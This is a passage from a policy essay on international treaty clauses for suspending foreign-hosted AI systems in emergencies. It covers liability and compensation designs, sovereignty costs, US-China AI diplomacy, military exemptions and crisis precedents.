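With no liability, C would ask for a suspension even if the chance were 1%. It would expect to save $200,000 at home, while the company would lose $9.9 million on average. C's government might not notice that loss, since it falls on foreigners who don't vote in C.

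If C has to pay half of any loss, it makes the first request and not the second. In this example, any share between about 3% and 85% leads C to the right decision in both cases, so the exact figure matters less than avoiding the extremes. The case against full liability also depends on who benefits. If all $60 million of harm would fall on C, full liability would lead it to the right decision, at least if its officials judged the odds calmly.

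Governments that must pay for a wrongful suspension might hesitate to request one. An official whose mistaken request costs the treasury $100 million will have to explain it, whereas one who waits can blame the attacker. People can be slow to use a stop even when they have nothing to lose by using it. In February 2026, as Perez recounts, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. Governments have more experience with emergencies than commuters do, but a large potential bill gives them another reason to wait.

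Having to pay also deters rich states less. A great power might consider $10 million a low price for switching off a rival's AI service during a crisis. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, warns in a commentary reproduced by ILSA that states can abuse measures of self-help, and that inequality between states makes this worse. So a state that abuses the clause should also temporarily lose its right to request suspensions.

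### Who pays under each design

The table applies six designs to the 40-hour halt. In the reasonable mistake, two independent sources pointed to the wrong machines. In the abusive request, C hid contrary evidence. In the overbroad halt, C asked in good faith to halt the whole building, based on a single source, although halting the company's machines would have been enough.

| Design | Reasonable mistake, $10 million | Abusive request, $10 million | Overbroad halt, $90 million excess |
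|---|---|---|---|
| C pays for everything | C: $10 million | C: $10 million | C: $90 million |
| Nobody is liable | Company: $10 million | Company: $10 million | Owner and other customers: $90 million |
| Common fund | Fund: $10 million | Fund: $10 million | Fund: $90 million |
| Liability capped at $20 million | C: $10 million | C: $10 million | C: $20 million; owner and other customers: $70 million |
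| Liability only for bad faith | Company: $10 million | C: $10 million | Owner and other customers: $90 million |
| Shares based on evidence, with a fund | C: $1 million; fund: $9 million | C: $10 million | C: $45 million; fund: $45 million |

American courts apply something close to full liability to preliminary injunctions, which are court orders made before trial. A company that obtains one normally has to post security to cover the losses it causes if the order turns out to be wrong. But the federal government is exempt, so the rule does not bind federal authorities acting in an emergency.

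A common fund guarantees that victims get paid even if C is poor or obstructive. States could finance it with a levy on large data centers, much as companies that receive oil by sea finance an international fund for tanker spills. The fund could also settle cases without a finding of fault by making an "ex gratia payment", which financial rules published by the OPCW (2020) define as one made without legal liability. C would then not have to reveal its intelligence sources in a lawsuit. But if the fund always pays, C has no financial reason to check its evidence.

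A cap protects a small state from a ruinous bill, but in the table it leaves the other customers $70 million short. The cap should never apply to abuse, because a hostile government would then know the most it could have to pay.

If C were liable only for bad faith, it would often escape liability, because the company would have to prove what C's officials were thinking and the best evidence would be in C's secret files. A suspension ordered in good faith can also cause harm on this scale. The *Saiga* tribunal awarded damages without having to decide whether Guinea's officers sincerely believed they were enforcing a valid law.

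Basing C's share on its evidence gives C a reason to look for a second source before it requests a suspension. In principle, the share could equal the probability that the alarm was false. In the earlier testing example, that would be 9% after two independent positive tests and 82% after one. Nobody would know these probabilities in a real dispute, so the table uses fixed steps: C pays a tenth if two independent sources supported the request, half if only one did, and all of it if C hid or ignored contrary evidence. Both sides would argue about whether the sources were independent, but they could settle that by tracing where the data came from.

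This design is the best of the six, though C would owe $45 million in the overbroad case. Capping liability for honest mistakes, with the fund paying the rest, would make the design easier for a small state to accept.

### Claims the company could bring itself

If the treaty provides no compensation, the company will look for someone to sue. Its contract with the data center probably won't help, since such contracts commonly exclude losses caused by government orders.

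State immunity is an obstacle to suing C in the courts of A or B. Under this rule, a country's courts generally do not judge another state's governmental acts, and an order to protect hospitals is clearly such an act. The UN's 2004 convention on state immunity makes an exception for harm done on the court's own territory, but only for death, injury or damage to tangible property, and only if the person who caused the harm was in the country at the time. A remote halt that leaves the machines intact meets neither condition. C cannot plead this immunity in its own courts, but its law may still block the claim. The United States, for example, lets people sue it for some wrongs but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

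An international body would probably be immune as well. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. If such a body can order suspensions, the treaty must give people harmed by them a place to bring claims.

Under an investment treaty, a foreign investor can bring a claim against the host state in an international tribunal instead of a national court, for example if the state seized its property or treated it unfairly. The company could bring such a claim only against B, because it has invested nothing in C, and only if A and B have such a treaty. A tribunal might also doubt that renting machines counts as an investment. A foreign owner of the data center would have a stronger case, since it owns a building in B.

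B would argue that it acted in an emergency, but the result would be hard to predict. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, two American investors in gas companies, CMS and LG&E, brought claims under the same investment treaty. The CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded CMS about $133 million, while the LG&E tribunal excused Argentina for roughly 17 months of the crisis. It would also be odd for B to pay heavily for obeying a suspension clause while C, which made the mistake, paid nothing. States could agree that a suspension under the clause does not breach their investment treaties, but that would be fair only if the clause itself provided compensation for the company.

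The company could also ask A to take up its case, but A might decline for diplomatic reasons. A could normally claim only for its own nationals, so each third-state customer would need its own government's help.

Guilfoyle describes a more practical arrangement, which many countries use for visiting troops. If foreign soldiers damage a farmer's barn, the host government handles the claim and then recovers part of the cost from the soldiers' government. In NATO's version, the sending state usually pays 75% when it alone is responsible. European treaties on cross-border policing take a similar approach. Guilfoyle considers these special arrangements, which displace the ordinary rules on immunity, and doubts that they show any general duty on the host to pay. A suspension treaty would therefore have to create the duty expressly:

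> The host state shall compensate any person, of any nationality, for direct losses caused by a suspension that proves unfounded or excessive, unless that person caused or concealed the grounds for it. The host state may recover the full amount from a requesting state that acted carelessly or in bad faith. Otherwise, the requesting state shall repay the host state one tenth of the compensation if two independent sources supported the request, or half if only one did, and the common fund shall repay the rest. A state or operator that unnecessarily widens or prolongs a suspension shall bear the resulting loss. The host state shall not be finally liable merely because it consented or stayed silent.

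Under this text, every customer could claim from one office in B, and B would recover the money from C and the fund. B would still pay for its own delays. If its engineers found the mistake after 10 hours but its officials left the machines off for another 30, B could not recover $7.5 million of the $10 million. The treaty would have to define "direct losses", because a halt to one AI service could also harm thousands of businesses that use it, and the fund could not pay them all. If C refused to repay B, the fund could cover C's share, and C could not make further requests until it had settled the debt, except where lives were in immediate danger.

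## Whether states would accept the loss of control

Compensation would protect the company and the other customers, but B's government would still have to explain to its parliament why a foreign request can stop computers in B. The sovereignty cost of a treaty is what a state gives up when others can decide matters on its territory. It is low when B sometimes has to accept a result it dislikes, such as a halt it would not have ordered. It is higher when B loses authority over a whole class of decisions, because B cannot know in advance which ones will come up. It is highest when outsiders come between a government and the people it governs, for example when C gives orders directly to a data center in B.

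B would therefore give up the least control under a duty on the host state that includes a right to refuse for good cause. It would give up more control to a council that can outvote it, and the most if C could disable machines remotely.

Governments still have reasons to accept the loss of control. B promises to stop systems that harm C in return for the same promise from C, since neither knows which of them will need help first. B also gets some protection against accidents in other countries, which it cannot prevent by regulating its own companies. Finally, a government may want to bind its successors. If ministers fear that the next government will be too close to the AI industry to stop a dangerous system, they may favor a treaty with a long notice period for withdrawal, because it would be harder for that government to back out. This may also lead the opposition to vote against the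 treaty.

Alter (2008) argues that a state compromises its sovereignty when it gives courts power to bind the state itself, but is less likely to compromise it when the courts bind others. A suspension clause binds only countries that have AI systems to suspend, so the loss of sovereignty varies a great deal between states.

### Which states gain

Suppose that over ten years every state makes four justified requests, each saving it $20 million, and that each halt a state must carry out costs it $10 million in disruption. The table uses these invented figures, then a lower cost for a halt that stops only the machines named in the request.

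| Type of state | Requests received | Net result at $10 million a halt | Net result at $3 million a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI companies or large data centers | 0 | +$80 million | +$80 million |
| Host of foreign data centers | 6 | +$20 million | +$62 million |
| Home of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models | 20 | −$120 million | +$20 million |

The states whose consent matters most have the most to lose, but narrower suspensions could leave them with a net gain. The table leaves out the value a state places on making its own decisions, which a great power may rank above any of the gains or losses shown.

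The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that Washington has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. The paper also argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

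Host states have mixed interests. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Such hosts compete on cheap energy, fast permits and subsidies, and an added risk of shutdown would make them less attractive. Their tenants' home governments also have concerns. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that a host's laws may let it compel companies to disclose data or change their operations. If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, hosts could also use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute. A suspension clause would add to these concerns, because it could give an Emirati authority a treaty duty to stop an American system at a third country's request. Washington might respond by keeping its most valuable training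 runs at home and placing only everyday services abroad.

States with neither AI companies nor large data centers have the most to gain from a suspension clause, but they may not push for one. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI technology and care more about access to it than about rules. A small state may decide that protection against a hypothetical attack isn't worth annoying its chip supplier.

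States also disagree about how much foreign intrusion into computer networks the law already forbids. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions on this question.

- France and the African Union, which speaks for 55 states, hold that any unauthorized access by a foreign state violates sovereignty.
- Japan and most Western states require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with government functions.
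- Britain does not accept that international law yet contains a separate rule of this kind, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. Both thereby keep more freedom for their own operations abroad.

A remote halt causes a loss of functionality, so without B's consent it would be unlawful under the first two positions. Britain and the United States have less need for a treaty that permits such operations, and might dislike one that limits them. But Kurosaki argues that their stance now leaves their own AI infrastructure exposed, since they have no clear legal ground to object when an intruder copies a model's weights without damaging anything. A suspension clause could partly protect them if it stated which foreign interference members accept and prohibited the rest.

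Kurosaki thinks that the law is moving toward the stricter position, partly because governments increasingly treat AI as a national asset. By January 2026, more than 50 countries had started nearly 130 initiatives to build AI capabilities free of foreign control. If the law moves that way, advance consent will become more valuable to states that want to act abroad. Japan may be one, since its cyberdefense rules already authorize "remote access and neutralization measures".

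### Features that lower the cost

*The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, compares agreements by their membership, scope, centralization, voting rules and flexibility. A drafter can adjust each of these. A central office that only collects information is the least intrusive kind, so a shared register of incidents would take little control away from B. A veto protects a state that has one, but it can cause deadlock. A sunset clause for the treaty itself, rather than for each suspension, lets members see how the treaty works before they commit for longer. Commodity agreements, for example, typically run for five to seven years before members have to renew them.

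Escape clauses offer a different kind of flexibility. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines one as a provision that lets a country suspend its obligations under an agreement without breaking or leaving it. Most trade agreements have one so that a government can temporarily protect an industry when imports surge.

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two governments first negotiate the penalty for using the escape clause, then set their trade barriers in each period under domestic pressure that neither can predict. If the penalty is too high, a government under extreme pressure abandons the agreement. If it is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. With a moderate penalty, a government uses the clause in the rare bad period, accepts the penalty, and then returns to cooperation. They also conclude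 that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because no government is stuck forever with a poor bargain.

A suspension treaty might let B refuse a valid request by paying C a fixed sum. Suppose a halt usually costs B $10 million, but occasionally the machines run something worth $500 million to its government. Leaving the treaty would cost B $200 million in lost protection. Without an escape clause, B would comply with the ordinary requests and quit over the exceptional one. With a fee of $50 million, it would comply with the ordinary requests, pay to refuse the exceptional one and stay in the treaty. Any fee between $10 million and $200 million would have the same effect.

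The analogy with trade has limits. Money can make up for a lost export order, but a $50 million payment would not reopen a hospital during an attack. In the model, each government also tolerates the other's use of the escape clause because it may need the clause itself. That holds when both countries host data centers, but not when one is home to twenty AI companies and the other has none. An escape clause for suspensions should therefore cover only a short list of systems, and B should still have to restrict those systems' outside connections.

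### How states have responded to similar terms

Between 2004 and 2010 the United States signed agreements with eleven countries on boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. The eleven include Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which run the three largest ship registries in the world. At least one of the agreements, with the Bahamas, does not treat silence as consent.

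States were more cautious in global negotiations. An early proposal for the 2005 SUA protocol would have treated four hours of silence as consent for every party. Other governments objected, and the rule became opt-in. A default-consent timer for AI would probably meet the same objection and become opt-in too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that nearly all states can accept an intrusive rule. Its 193 parties, including the United States and China, all gave up the right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no party is known to have requested one, so the commitment is untested. The United States also protected itself through its 1998 implementing law, which lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. A government could weaken a suspension clause in the same way, so members should have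 to show each other their implementing laws before the clause takes effect.

On July 18, 2025, the United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, largely on grounds of sovereignty. Amendments to these regulations, too, bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, which in this case was one day away. The amendments left WHO's emergency recommendations non-binding, and a government that refuses even these terms is unlikely to let an outside body switch off a data center.

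Selection effects weaken all of these comparisons. The United States chose which countries to ask for boarding agreements, and several of them earn fees by registering foreign-owned ships, so a search rarely affects their own citizens' businesses. Halting a data center, by contrast, might cut off services to the host country's own banks and ministries. The agreements are largely reciprocal on paper, but in practice the US Navy and Coast Guard do the boarding. Existing treaties also contain only what survived negotiation, so the sample omits clauses that governments refused to discuss. The American rejection has the opposite bias, because the United States was already leaving the WHO and might have rejected almost anything associated with it.

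In the boarding agreements, a powerful state collected advance consent from smaller ones, and that pattern seems likely to recur. The first suspension clauses might therefore appear in bilateral deals in which the United States supplies chips and the host country agrees to halt systems at US request. Such deals would be easier to conclude than a general treaty, but they would not help a country like C.

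### Where Washington and Beijing stand

In July 2025 China became the first major power to propose a world organization for AI cooperation, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The two positions are closer than they look, because a government can sponsor an organization without agreeing to obey it, and China's objection to outside verification would apply to its own organization too.

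The two governments have made more progress with each other. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who consider such talks useful for learning about China's advances and vulnerabilities. In September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first session of the dialogue took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

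Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The governments did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

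On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the planned U.S.-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. The wider dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A suspension clause would have to specify both.

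Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

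China and the United States have thus accepted warnings and the principle of human control, which limit their sovereignty only slightly, but neither has agreed to let outsiders make decisions about its own systems. Their shared language might still support part of a suspension treaty. A system that its operator cannot stop is hardly under human control, so a duty to maintain working shutdown controls at home would follow from what China has said and from what Bessent says both leaders accept. But Trump's public position has changed several times since September, so it is a poor guide to what the United States would sign in a year.

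### Four reasons to refuse

#### Military systems

No government will let a rival switch off its air defenses. Existing agreements usually avoid this problem by exempting military systems. The SUA Convention does not apply to warships, the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defense. A Völkerrechtsblog post also proposes leaving military AI to separate treaties, whereas Scholefield and colleagues would prefer to include military models.

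A military exemption for AI would be hard to limit because the same companies serve military and civilian customers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions that the US government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million for military uses of AI. If the exemption covered every model an army uses, it might cover most frontier models. If it covered every data center with a military customer, state B's defense ministry could exempt an entire data center by renting one rack in it.

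A drafter could instead exempt only machines that a state has declared in advance, under seal, as exclusively military. The exemption should also remove only the power of outsiders to order a halt. If a declared system attacked C's hospitals, B would still have to stop it and confirm that it had done so.

Military customers also expose the other users of a shared data center to attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Iranian state media justified the strike on the Bahrain center by saying it supported American military and intelligence operations. No suspension clause would have restrained a country at war, but a host that wants to keep its civilian services safe has its own reasons to separate them from military work.

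#### Secrecy

Secrecy is a stronger objection to limits on training than to an emergency halt. Inspectors may need a company's code, and perhaps its weights, to check that it is training within a limit, but C mainly needs to see that the attack has stopped to check that a halt has worked. Inspections can also be designed to protect secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a visit.

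The sealed copy that B keeps as evidence is more of a problem, because a Chinese or American company renting machines in B might not trust B's authority with its weights. B could encrypt the copy so that it opens only with two keys, one held by the company. If the company refused to use its key, the tribunal could draw the same inference against it as for any other withheld record.

#### Commercial loss

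Narrow halts and compensation address most of the direct loss, but not competition between hosts. If customers think a data center in a member state is more likely to be shut down, some will rent in a country outside the treaty. This is mainly a problem for small agreements, because customers have fewer places to go as more hosts join.

#### A switch that enemies could exploit

B might trust C's present government and still worry about the next one. Patell and Guest examine this problem for a different promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. They point out that a state's intentions can change when its officials change, and that a state can gain more from breaking a promise as its power grows. A state can arrange to suffer more if it breaks a promise, for example by staking its reputation on keeping it, or it can give up the means of breaking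 it.

A suspension clause is better if only the host state's own staff can operate the switch, even though the host state can then delay a suspension. The objection about loss of control has the clearest remedy of the four, and it is also the best argument for host-state control.

### Opt-in annexes and small groups

A state that will not accept the whole clause might accept part of it. Völkerrechtsblog recommends that an AI organization start with a framework treaty and add protocols later, so that obligations can grow as governments come to agree. A suspension treaty could begin with contact points, incident reports and a duty to maintain shutdown controls. One annex could add the default-consent timer, and another could let C send orders directly to foreign operators.

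The states most willing to join an optional annex may have the fewest AI systems to suspend. Drafters can reduce this problem by letting only states that accept an annex use it against others. A host that wants fast help for its own hospitals would then have to offer fast help in return. This rule would put less pressure on the United States, which can often get what it wants from a smaller host without a treaty.

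A small group could also begin without either great power. If Australia, Britain, Japan and the European Union agreed to act on each other's suspension requests, their clause would cover every data center on their territory, including those that American companies rent. It would not cover the shutoff controls those companies keep in the United States, so some suspensions would be less precise. An operator could also move its agent to a server outside the group's territory.

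The United States might also object. Britain, Japan and Australia have signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative of December 2025 with 24 signatories. Kurosaki reports that the declaration commits them to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". A halt under a published treaty with a right of appeal is not obviously undue, but the group should settle this with the United States before the first emergency. Even with these gaps, a small group seems the most realistic way to get a binding clause soon, because its members already trust each other's courts and most of them host far more AI systems than they build.

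### Whether only a crisis will bring agreement

Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic about agreement in normal times. They allow for limited coordination in narrow areas, but argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry attack of 2017 as events that led to new rules or stronger institutions, and COVID-19 as a cautionary example.

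Several treaties that would serve as models for a suspension clause fit the argument. The oil-sharing agreement followed the 1973 crisis, and the 2005 health regulations followed the SARS outbreak. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits less well. Its inspection rights, among the strongest that states have accepted, came from more than a decade of negotiation and the end of the Cold War, although chemical attacks in the 1980s added pressure. The US-China incident channel is also a small counterexample, since the two governments agreed to it after a summer of alarming incidents but before any catastrophe.

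The larger difficulty is that states kept control of their own reactors and financial rules even after these crises. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires them to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, but it gives nobody the power to close a foreign reactor. Ukraine kept running other reactors at Chernobyl until December 2000, when it closed the last one after negotiating with the G7 and the European Union, which promised financial help. After the financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board, whose standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them.

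WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017, is the closest example to the hospital case. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. A security researcher stopped most of its spread the same day by registering a web address that the program checked before running. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the attack led to stronger national cyber authorities and clearer norms for state behavior in cyberspace. It did not lead states to accept foreign requests to shut down computers on their territory.

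After COVID-19, governments became more protective of their authority. The pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025 expressly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. An AI disaster could make governments similarly protective, especially if B denied that the system was on its territory or C first accused the wrong country.

The record therefore suggests that a crisis would make it much easier to secure a duty to report and some funding for shutdown controls, but would not by itself persuade states to give up the final decision. An AI emergency might still lead them to concede more than they did in earlier crises, because a temporary halt is a smaller sacrifice for a state than closing a reactor that supplies its electricity.

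Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts before a crisis. The same Chatham House paper suggests that drafters could begin now and leave enforcement, burden-sharing and the limits of sovereignty until states approve the treaty and bring it into force. This approach works well for contact points, request forms and rules about evidence, which governments could test in joint exercises, but badly for the question of who decides, since every other provision depends on the answer. A better off-the-shelf text would contain two or three complete versions, one for each possible decider, so that governments in a hurry could at least choose between rules that had been thought through.
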